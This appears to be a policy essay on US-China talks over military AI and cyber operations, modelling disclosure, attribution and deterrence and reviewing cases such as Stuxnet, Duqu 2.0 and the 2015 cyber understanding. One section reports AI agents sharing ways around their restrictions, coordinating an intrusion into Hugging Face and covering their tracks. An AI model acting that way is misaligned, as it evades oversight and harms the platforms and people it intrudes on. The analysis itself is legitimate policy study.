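Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and the incident channel were confidence-building measures, meant to make each country more transparent to the other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they had no means of enforcement or verification.

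In Lonergan's view, both governments face a trade-off because they are competing for the military benefits of AI, including better intelligence, faster command and autonomous weapons, but also fear what might happen if AI influences decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. China also warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. A measure that reduces the chance of a misunderstanding without restricting the competition is therefore easier for both to accept than a limit on forces.

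The understanding that Bessent described would go further. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions restricts how armed forces may use a technology, so it counts as arms control under Lamberth and Scharre's broad definition, even if it is informal and very hard to check.

To use a notification channel, governments also have to disclose things they might prefer to hide. Suppose a Chinese model accidentally breaks into an American network. A prompt warning could stop Washington from treating the intrusion as an attack, but it would also reveal what the model could do and that its controls had failed. Say Beijing rates the harm from sending the warning, in lost secrets and embarrassment, at 10 points, and the harm from the Americans discovering an unexplained intrusion at 50. It should then send the warning only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Governments are therefore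 most likely to use the channel for incidents the other side would have noticed anyway, which is still useful because those incidents are the most likely to cause a crisis.

### What each side has revealed

The United States has been clearer about process than about weapons. It wants alerts about serious incidents and an exchange of testing methods, prefers a bilateral channel to global rules, and does not want to lose its lead in AI as a result of any of this. China has said it wants to keep humans in control and prevent misuse. Roytburg reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September.

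Actions that hurt the state taking them are better evidence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Trump might have wanted a friendly atmosphere at the time, so the decision suggests that Washington cares more about keeping computing power from China than about goodwill in the dialogue. Domestic politics may also have influenced the timing.

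China's behaviour over chips is harder to interpret. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best, but Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders. According to Lee, Beijing held back earlier purchases because officials disagreed about becoming dependent on American technology. So China asks for looser controls while declining much of what it is already allowed to buy. It may want better chips than the H200, or it may value self-reliance above computing power. An American offer of more H200s in exchange for a limit on military AI might therefore be worth very little to Beijing.

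EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, all of which could be sensitive.

| What the governments have not disclosed | What an answer might reveal |
|---|---|
| Which incidents call for an alert | Which failures each side thinks likely |
| Whether the channel covers military systems, and which ones | Where each side's forces rely on AI |
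| Who will staff it | Whether soldiers, intelligence officers or economic officials are in charge |
| What must follow an alert | How quickly each side can investigate its own models |
| What it means for a human to be "involved" | How much delay each side's weapons can tolerate |

The two governments may not have decided how to handle the matters behind these gaps, or they may have decided and not told the public. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. Without such criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If LaRoche is right, the gaps are a problem for the negotiators as well as for outsiders. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that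 distrust could hinder even those.

### What votes and declarations show

The United States and China have also taken public positions on military AI at larger meetings. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Thirty-five endorsed a set of 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not. Both had endorsed a looser call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States signed that summit's document but China did not.

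Fear of disclosure is a poor explanation for the refusals to sign in A Coruña. The principles encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI only where doing so was consistent with national security, so a signatory could have withheld anything it chose.

In 2023 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against another such resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and China abstained again. At the Geneva review conference a year later, the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty.

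China has appeared more open to a ban in the Geneva talks. It has said that it would support prohibiting some autonomous weapons, but a paper it submitted in 2018 defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human control, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways that went beyond its makers' expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China gives up almost nothing by offering to ban it, and the offer reveals very little about the weapons China does want.

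The American votes mostly reflect who was in office. The US armed forces' need for autonomous weapons probably changed much less between 2023 and 2025 than the president's view of international rules did. Since the Trump administration objects to global regulation in general, its votes are also weak evidence of whether it objects to a particular limit. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By Bessent's account, Trump agreed at the same summit that humans must be involved in military decisions, although someone who knew only the public position would have predicted that he would not.

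A government's vote in the General Assembly can also be unrelated to how much it cares about the result. Suppose a government values limits on autonomous weapons at 60 points, but the resolution will pass by a wide margin and bind nobody. Voting for it earns 2 points of goodwill abroad, and voting against it earns 3 points at home. The government votes against it, because its vote won't affect whether the weapons are limited and 3 points are better than 2.

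Positions in the Geneva talks have more effect because those talks work by consensus. But if Russia is certain to block a treaty, American and Chinese delegates can stay vague about whether they would accept one. China could even support a treaty in public, confident that it will never have to sign it.

Even a sincere vote shows a country's position on only one text. If China voted for human control of weapons and, separately, for freer trade in chips, nobody could tell from those votes which it would give up to get the other.

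## How do deniable cyber operations change the incentive to conceal?

A rival needs more detail than a vote provides to learn what a government would give up for something else. In cyber talks, that detail may help the rival carry out an attack that nobody can trace. Joe Biden's list of 16 sectors was too broad to create this problem. But suppose state G is considering telling its rival, H, that it most wants protection for one type of controller in its power grid. G's engineers cannot defend that controller well.

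Let *b* be what H would gain by attacking the controllers, *a* the chance that G could attribute the attack to H, and *r* the harm G's retaliation would do to H. H attacks if *b* is greater than *a* × *r*. With *b* = 2 and *r* = 8, H attacks when *a* is below 0.25.

Suppose the disclosure would improve G's deal by 3 points, and G would lose 10 points if H attacked the controllers. If *a* is 0.6, H would expect an attack to gain it 2 points and lose it 4.8 to retaliation, so it doesn't attack, and the disclosure leaves G 3 points better off. If *a* is 0.1, H expects to lose only 0.8 points to retaliation, so it attacks, and G loses 7 points overall.

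A small improvement in attribution may change nothing. Raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 does not help G, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 makes disclosure safe. G will rarely know *b* and *r* well enough to find this threshold. If it can only estimate the probability of an attack, it should disclose when that probability is below 30%, because its expected loss is then less than 3 points.

This model leaves out several possibilities. H might hold back because it wants the talks to succeed, or it might attack and fail. G might fix the controllers before saying anything, or identify H and still decide that retaliation is too dangerous. G might also blame the wrong country, and somebody other than H might learn about the controllers.

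### Promises that are safe to break

Deniability also makes H's promises less informative. Suppose a state gains 2 points of goodwill by signing a pledge to leave power grids alone, and loses 8 if it is caught breaking the pledge. G thinks H is equally likely to be sincere or to be planning to hack the grid anyway.

If *a* is 0.6, an insincere state expects to lose 4.8 points by signing and cheating, so it refuses to sign. A signature then shows that H is sincere. If *a* is 0.1, an insincere state expects to gain 1.2 points, so sincere and insincere states both sign and G's estimate stays at 50%.

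Deniable cyber operations also hurt sincere states. To be believed, these states have to do something that an insincere state would not, such as opening their hacking units to inspection. They therefore have to disclose more when disclosure is most dangerous.

### Why states rarely show their exploits

If G shows H an exploit to prove that it could retaliate, H can fix the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem, because H cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has seen. By contrast, Soviet leaders could parade nuclear missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile did little to help the Americans stop it.

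G could make a vaguer threat, but someone who was bluffing could make the same one. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are generally far more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent. They allow for exceptions, such as code hidden in hardware that the victim cannot reach in time.

Secret intrusions can also make war more likely. In Fearon's example, two evenly matched states are dividing $100, and each expects $30 from a war. Suppose one secretly disables the other's missile launch system and is now certain to win. It expects $80, while its unsuspecting rival still expects $30, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Revealing the intrusion would correct the rival's estimate, but the rival would then repair the system. The networks that control nuclear weapons are probably among the best protected, but *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* reports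 that technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible.

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, advise governments to consider, before revealing a capability, whether it is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. Their Cold War cases fit this advice fairly well, although some rest on allegations by spies.

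| American capability | How the Soviet Union could respond | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet command systems | Fix the weaknesses, probably fairly easily | Concealed it |
| Tracking missile submarines in the 1960s | Make the submarines quieter | Concealed it, until a spy ring exposed it and the Soviets adapted |
| Listening to air-defence radio in 1983 | Change procedures and encryption, slowly and at great expense | Revealed it, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner |
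| Stealth aircraft in the 1980s | Look for a way to detect them | Let the Soviets learn that they worked, but apparently fed them false details about how |

Like CANOPY WING, an exploit is usually better concealed, because a patch costs far less than a new submarine. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends revealing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details, as the United States did with stealth. This is harder with an exploit. G could black out a test grid in front of H's observers, but H would then know where to search for the flaw, as it would after a zero-knowledge proof.

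### How long does an exploit last?

Exploits used to last for years. RAND Corporation research, cited in Smeets's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* (Council on Foreign Relations), found that exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker lasted seven years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. Other people found and published almost 6% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. At that annual rate, an exploit would have a 73% chance of surviving for five years if such discovery were the only risk. If AI raised the annual risk to 50%, the chance would fall to 3%.

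Nobody has yet measured how much the surge in AI-found flaws in 2026 has shortened these lifespans. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws because they searched so little of the world's software. AI can search far more of it. An attacker's stockpile is the set of flaws it has found that defenders have not, so the effect of wider searches on the stockpile is easy to calculate for a program with 1,000 flaws if both sides search independently and equally well.

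| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender finds the same flaw | Left in the attacker's stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 980 | 10 |

As more flaws are found, each exploit becomes steadily less likely to last, but the stockpile of exploits grows before it shrinks. Chauvin guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and earlier methods together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined, which would put that code past the point where the stockpile starts to shrink. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the stockpile will shrink sooner.

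However, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that the new models have sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the patch at risk. Chauvin expects this to make 2026 and 2027 difficult, especially for critical infrastructure, whose owners rarely update their devices.

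A state has less reason to keep an exploit secret if it expects the exploit to stop working soon. Suppose an exploit is worth 1 point to the state for each year it works, and revealing it would improve a deal by 3 points. The state would keep the exploit secret if it expected it to last seven years, but would reveal it if it expected only two. However, the rival may offer less than 3 points in return if it expects to find the flaw soon anyway.

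The state could also use the exploit before it expires, perhaps during the talks. Smeets writes that governments that buy exploits face the same "use it or lose it" pressure, because the seller may have other customers who use the exploits carelessly.

Secrecy about exploits matters less than Gartzke and Lindsay's argument implies, for two reasons. If a utility takes years to update its controllers, an attacker can reveal an exploit as a threat because it will keep working in the meantime. And a state whose AI quickly finds replacements loses little by revealing one exploit. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) includes, in its criteria for revealing a capability, how easily a state can take the next step in a competition. A state with such an AI may also boast about the AI's skill at finding flaws without naming any.

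Skilled hackers also use deception. Lawfare argues that it matters far more than exploits to the most capable attackers, who often have plenty of flaws to choose from. A state that lost most of its exploits could therefore still break into a rival's networks by tricking the people who run them.

### When there are several suspects

G will usually have more than one suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers. The defender sees imperfect evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of the code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It may miss an attack, detect one that never happened or blame the wrong suspect. Retaliating against the wrong suspect leaves the defender worse off, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough.

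In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The department suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after each attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear and attack more often. Conversely, if H keeps a pledge to stop hacking G's grid, G suspects H less after an attack and other countries more, so those countries have more reason to stop as well.

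Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues found that it can backfire. In one of their examples, the United States is trying to deter North Korea but often cannot tell an attack from a false alarm. North Korea has 400 opportunities to attack and takes 100 of them. Alarms go off for 75 of these attacks and on 75 of the 300 occasions when there is no attack. Half of the alarms are therefore real, which is just enough for the United States to be willing to retaliate.

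American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in 25 of the 100 attacks. Of the other alarms, 50 are real and 75 are false. Because only 40% are real, the United States no longer wants to retaliate after them. The snippet turns up too rarely to deter North Korea by itself, so North Korea attacks more often until half of the remaining alarms are real again. By then it is using a third of its opportunities to attack instead of a quarter.

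Detecting more attacks can cause a similar problem. In another of their hypothetical examples, Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect these, but they look like Saudi attacks. Iran is now less than 75% sure that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, this increase makes Iran less sure about apparently Israeli attacks too, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel goes from using 80% of its opportunities to attack to using all of them, and Saudi Arabia goes from 50% to all.

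In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and detecting more attacks helps as long as the attackers are no harder to identify than before.

An improvement in a state's investigators can backfire only if attackers know about it, so the state should advertise improvements that deter attacks and hide the kind that would have encouraged North Korea. Baliga and colleagues doubt that attackers would stay completely unaware of them, but even partial secrecy might help.

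A defender can also do better by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. It should retaliate more readily after some kinds of evidence, but sometimes less readily when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should also concentrate on the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive.

### False flags and spoilers

In a false-flag operation, an attacker disguises its attack as somebody else's. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues found that attackers prefer to imitate countries that are aggressive and easy to identify, because a defender readily believes the evidence against them. China's reputation for hacking therefore makes it a tempting country to imitate,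 so Chinese hackers can plausibly deny attacks they did carry out.

Confidential disclosure makes a rival easier to frame. If G tells only H about its weak controllers and somebody then attacks them, G will suspect H. H knows this, so it has more reason not to attack than if G had published the information. But a third country that learns of the disclosure through a spy can attack the controllers and expect G to blame H, so H might prefer not to be told.

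Some third countries may want the talks to fail. Suppose such a spoiler gains 2 points from the attack itself and has a 30% chance of being identified by G, in which case it would lose 8. Its expected loss of 2.4 exceeds its gain, so it would normally hold back. But if there is also a 50% chance that G blames H and walks out, which would give the spoiler another 4 points, its expected gain rises to 4 and it attacks. The model by Baliga and colleagues doesn't cover this motive, because its attackers gain nothing when the defender punishes somebody else.

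G could announce that it will not leave the talks over an intrusion it cannot confidently attribute. If the spoiler believes this, its extra gain disappears and it is deterred again. However, H can exploit this promise by hacking G and leaving enough doubt about who did it.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tried to gain overwhelming power through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyber attacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

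Cyber sabotage is an awkward basis for deterrence, because a saboteur that proves it has access is likely to lose it. If the sabotage is deniable, the victim may also mistake it for an ordinary failure. Suppose a fifth of large training runs fail anyway and a rival sabotages one run in ten, always successfully. Out of 100 runs, 10 fail because of sabotage, and 18 of the other 90 fail for ordinary reasons. A developer whose run fails would see only a 36% chance of sabotage. Iranian engineers made this kind of mistake when they blamed faulty parts for damage done by the Stuxnet worm.

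The threat of sabotage gives a leading state good reason to hide where and when its training runs take place. But secrecy may also lead its rivals to assume the worst. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that powerful AI would let it threaten their survival. It points out that rivals may doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them.

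Suppose a rival would lose 100 points if the United States used AI to crush it, and 30 points if it started a conflict to prevent this. The rival puts the chance that dominance is possible at 70%, the chance that the United States achieves it if so at 70%, and the chance that a dominant United States would crush its rivals at 80%. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about 39 points, which is more than 30, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last estimate to 60%, the expected loss falls to about 29 points, and the rival does not attack. The reassurance works even though the rival still thinks a dominant United States would probably crush it.

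In this situation, the United States would want its rivals to know its intentions but not its progress, since news of a breakthrough would raise the first two estimates. But intentions are much harder to prove. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it became dominant, because the gains from breaking its word might far outweigh any audience cost. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals later.

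### When an intrusion might be an accident

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents took over a defunct German software wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and covered their tracks. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) recounts both incidents and argues that the United States and China should agree on what to do when an AI system does something that neither government ordered.

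Covering one's tracks used to be good evidence of intent, but it is weaker now that AI agents have done it without government orders. A government that hacks a rival through a company's AI agents can blame a malfunction, and the rival can no longer dismiss that explanation as absurd.

In the example of G and H, suppose G has a 60% chance of tracing an attack to a company in H. If G always holds H's government responsible, H expects to lose 4.8 points and doesn't attack the controllers. If G believes the attack was deliberate only 40% of the time, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, just below the 25% threshold, so H attacks. G can trace attacks as well as before, but it now also has to establish that somebody in H's government gave an order.

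G could demand compensation for accidents too. If H loses 4 points whenever G traces an attack but accepts that it was an accident, H's expected loss rises to 0.6 × (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4) = 3.4 points, which is enough to deter it. But governments would then have more reason to hide real accidents, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September depends on governments reporting them. A prompt report would not prove innocence either, since a government could copy the files it wanted before reporting the "accident".

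The excuse that an intrusion was accidental will not work equally well for everyone. TechCrunch reported in June that the US National Security Agency was preparing to use Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers embedded there, as Khalid notes. Chinese military researchers had already treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Chinese officials might therefore refuse to believe that an intrusion by an American company's agents was accidental, even if it was.

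### The case for less concealment

Attribution has improved, so there is less reason to keep weaknesses secret. In 2015 the US Defense Department said that it and the intelligence agencies had invested heavily in reducing hackers' anonymity, though the department had an interest in making attackers believe this. AI companies can now help identify attackers too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate spying on about 30 organisations. Khalid points out that the company caught the operation itself. Attackers can avoid this kind of detection by running open-weight models on their own computers, and Aspen Digital reports that those models are approaching closed models in ability.

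The exposure of past false flags is encouraging, but the record is incomplete because successful ones would still look like somebody else's work. Investigators may also take months to identify an attacker, while negotiators have to decide within days whether to keep talking. However, a state that hacks a rival to force a concession has to make clear what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects.

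Even when G knows who attacked it, proving this to others may mean revealing how it knows. The Reagan administration was willing to do this after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. A government whose evidence comes from an agent inside the rival's hacking unit would probably stay silent.

That silence can help the talks. If G knows that H was responsible but has not said so publicly, it can complain in private and H can withdraw its hackers without admitting anything, much as in Kurizaki's model of private threats. But if G cannot tell whether H was responsible, it doesn't know whom to complain to, and it has good reason to tell H less about its grid at the next meeting.

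## What happened when states negotiated while hacking each other?

Governments have often kept negotiating with rivals they knew or suspected were hacking them. The best-documented cases include the Iran nuclear talks, the 2015 US-China understanding on commercial theft, and a private meeting in Geneva in 2024.

### Sabotage at Natanz

In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. In October 2009, when the worm was already spreading, Iranian diplomats met diplomats from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany in Geneva to discuss a nuclear fuel swap. Over the next few months Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges. A Belarusian security firm found the worm in June 2010, and in November Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad,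 publicly admitted that software had caused problems with a limited number of machines.

In 2012 unnamed officials told the New York Times that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. Neither government has officially confirmed this. The worm's code was written for equipment arranged as it was at Natanz, which is strong evidence of what it targeted but not of who built it.

Sabotage and espionage affect negotiations differently. Suppose states J and K are dividing 100 points. Walking away is worth 50 points to J and 30 to K, and they normally split the remaining 20 evenly, so J gets 60 and K gets 40. If K sabotages J's weapons programme so that walking away is worth only 40 to J, they have 30 points left to split, and J gets 55 and K gets 45. If K instead reads J's messages and learns that J will accept anything above 50, it can offer J 51 and keep 49. In this example, K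 gains more from spying than from sabotage, and spying leaves J's programme undamaged.

Sabotage can improve K's deal even if J blames the damage on faulty parts, because J will still expect less from its programme. But if J doesn't notice the damage, it will keep holding out for more than 50 points, and K will gain nothing in the negotiation.

Any effect of Stuxnet on the talks is hard to find. By November 2013, when Iran signed an interim deal, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack. The sabotage may have gained time, but Iran had since replaced the machines. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Barack Obama credited sanctions with bringing Iran into negotiations. That is weak evidence that sabotage didn't help, since a president could hardly publicly credit an operation the government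 had never acknowledged.

The exposure of the American role in Stuxnet did not stop the talks either. About a month after the New York Times report, American officials met Iranians secretly in Oman. The final agreement of July 2015 provided for training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites against sabotage. Iran apparently asked for this because of its experience with Stuxnet, though the text does not mention the attack.

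### Spyware at the hotels

In June 2015, weeks before that agreement, the Moscow security company Kaspersky announced that it had found spyware it called Duqu 2.0 in three European hotels that had hosted the talks. Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015) said the spyware left no files on disk and changed no system settings, which made it extremely hard to detect.

Kaspersky, which did not name the hotels, found infections at three that were used for the Iran nuclear talks but none at the thousands of others it checked, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Spy Virus Linked to Israel Targeted Hotels Used for Iran Nuclear Talks*. Nextgov's *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels* (2015) reported that the attackers infected two of the three about two to three weeks before the negotiators arrived. The third infection seemed to date from 2014. The choice of hotels and the timing leave little doubt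 that the attackers wanted to spy on the talks.

The evidence about who they were is less direct:

- Kaspersky and the American company Symantec both found that the program shared code with the original Duqu, which security experts believed to be Israeli, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Lab Says Cyberattack Targeted Iran Talks Venue* (2015).
- It had more than 100 plug-ins and used several expensive exploits for unknown flaws. CIO's *The Duqu cyberespionage group compromised venues hosting Iran nuclear negotiations* reported that this pointed to a state.
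- The same group had attacked an event marking 70 years since the liberation of Auschwitz. The Wilson Quarterly's *Advanced malware is spying on the Iranian nuclear talks* considered the choice of victims perhaps the most convincing evidence against Israel.

Current and former American officials told The Wall Street Journal that they believed the original Duqu was an Israeli tool. Israel denied involvement in the hotel attacks.

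The code is better evidence of who was responsible than the choice of victims, because many governments, including those with delegates in the hotels, wanted to know what Iran would accept, and a ceremony attended by heads of state would interest most intelligence agencies. However, someone who had obtained the original program could have reused parts of its code. Israel is the most likely suspect, but this is an inference.

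If Israel was responsible, it was outside the talks and could use a leaked reservation point only to influence people who had to approve the deal, not to make a better offer. Global Voices' *Stuxnet-Like Digital Attack on Iran Nuclear Talks May Have Come from Israel* (2015) connected the discovery to a Wall Street Journal report from that March. American officials had told the newspaper that Israel was spying on the talks and passing details to members of Congress, many of whom opposed a deal. Israel denied spying on the Americans. American legislators could thus have learned of a confidential offer to Iran without either negotiating party choosing to disclose it.

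The negotiators reached their agreement five weeks after Kaspersky's announcement. No public account shows what the spyware collected, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the terms.

### How the United States prepared for the 2015 understanding

Washington dealt with Chinese commercial hacking by publishing much of its evidence first. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, later part of FireEye, traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. American officials called its findings essentially correct, and China called them unfounded. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) says that Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking that June diverted attention and weakened Washington's position.

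In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies, its first such charges against foreign government personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers and those who profited from their thefts. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of Chinese targets for sanctions. Pacific Forum (2016) judged that somebody had timed the leak to force action before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing at about the same time and apparently gave a similar warning in private.

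Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party security official, to Washington. The White House said Rice and Meng had "a frank and open exchange about cyber issues" (*Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting*). Others described the talks as "ugly", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2015), but they produced "substantial agreement", and the White House seemed to drop the sanctions. Days after Meng's visit, Obama still told American business leaders that measures were being prepared, so he seems to have kept up the public threat after the negotiations no longer required it.

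As emptywheel's *Cyber-Unicorn Journalists Shocked the Unicorn Didn’t Appear, Again* pointed out, China probably held the security-clearance files of at least two of the US officials who met Meng: James Comey of the FBI and Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary. The personal histories in such files might help someone put pressure on a negotiator, but they would not show the minimum terms Obama would accept.

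### A promise without a confession

On 25 September 2015 Obama announced that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, for commercial advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* notes that the two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to review the answers at meetings twice a year.

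Standing beside Obama, Xi said that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets, but he did not admit that China had stolen any. The promise concerned future conduct, so China could stop stealing without conceding past theft. The word "knowingly" gave both governments further protection. Obama said Xi had told him privately that China could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion of its people, and Obama accepted this.

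The understanding also left out spying for national security, which both countries wanted to continue. By asking only for an end to commercial theft, Washington revealed what mattered most to it and gave up demanding an end to other spying. As in Trager's model, a narrow demand like this is easier to believe than a complaint about all spying. But it created a loophole, because a stolen design for navigation software could help a Chinese company or guide a Chinese missile, and FireEye acknowledged that it often could not tell which use the thieves intended.

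### Did the understanding reduce hacking?

FireEye counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Of those break-ins, 182 were on American networks. It recorded more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported the fall as a sign that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

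Most of the fall in intrusions probably came before Obama and Xi made their pledge. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. If the number of intrusions had fallen from 70 to 5 at a constant monthly percentage rate over those 25 months, it would have been down to about 12 by September 2015, so 58 of the 65 fewer intrusions would have come before the pledge. The real decline was less smooth. It included a further dip before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that dip to avoid embarrassment.

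In 2015, War on the Rocks proposed testing Xi's sincerity by whether Chinese hacking dropped dramatically within weeks. But the numbers were already falling, so a low count that winter could not show whether his promise had made a difference.

The early decline is strong evidence against crediting the agreement, but weaker evidence against crediting American pressure, because it began around the time of the first indictments, in May 2014. The decline also followed Xi's move in February 2014 to take personal charge of internet security policy, and an anti-corruption campaign that made it riskier for officers to use state computers for private profit, so the starting date alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

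Lawfare argued that American exposure of Chinese hacking may have helped Xi find out what the hackers were doing. If so, Washington and Xi were in effect cooperating to stop unauthorised theft. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported a theory that purely commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi gave up little by promising to end it. But some thefts served large state companies. According to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, the oil company CNOOC asked military intelligence in 2012 for information on American oil and gas firms to help it in negotiations.

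The Strategist suggests that the army's hackers moved from commercial work to preparing for war as China reorganised its forces. The formal reorganisation came at the end of December 2015, too late to have started the decline, but it could help explain why the numbers stayed low in 2016.

Quieter methods could also explain the fall, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. Suppose it detected 70 out of every 100 in 2014. If better concealment explained the whole fall, FireEye would have detected only 5 out of 100 two years later. A combination of fewer intrusions and better concealment is more plausible. FireEye would also have detected five if the true number had halved and its detection rate had dropped to 10%.

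The Strategist found that groups linked to China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, remained active and hid their work better than earlier hackers had. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed a favourite one in late 2014. Another changed nothing between mid-2014 and June 2016, and FireEye could still see it attacking chemical companies. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods across the groups, so concealment probably explains only part of the fall.

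Segal reported in 2018 that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had reviewed China's compliance with the pledge and judged China to be in breach. The thefts may have resumed because the threat of sanctions had faded and relations were deteriorating over trade. Alternatively, some of the theft may never have stopped, because the Ministry of State Security took over work that the army had dropped.

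The understanding probably caused only a small part of the measured decline. American pressure and Xi's reforms both look more important, though nobody has shown which of the two mattered more. The talks did produce a definition of forbidden hacking that both governments publicly accepted, after years in which China had rejected the complaint.

### What did Wang Lei say in Geneva?

Since at least 2021, hackers known as Volt Typhoon have broken into American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. The US government says they work for China and are preparing to disrupt these services if there is a war. In public, China has blamed a criminal gang or accused the United States of inventing the story.

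In December 2024, about a dozen American and Chinese officials met for half a day in Geneva. Nate Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, led the meeting. The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous the intrusions were, or how far Washington would regard them as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

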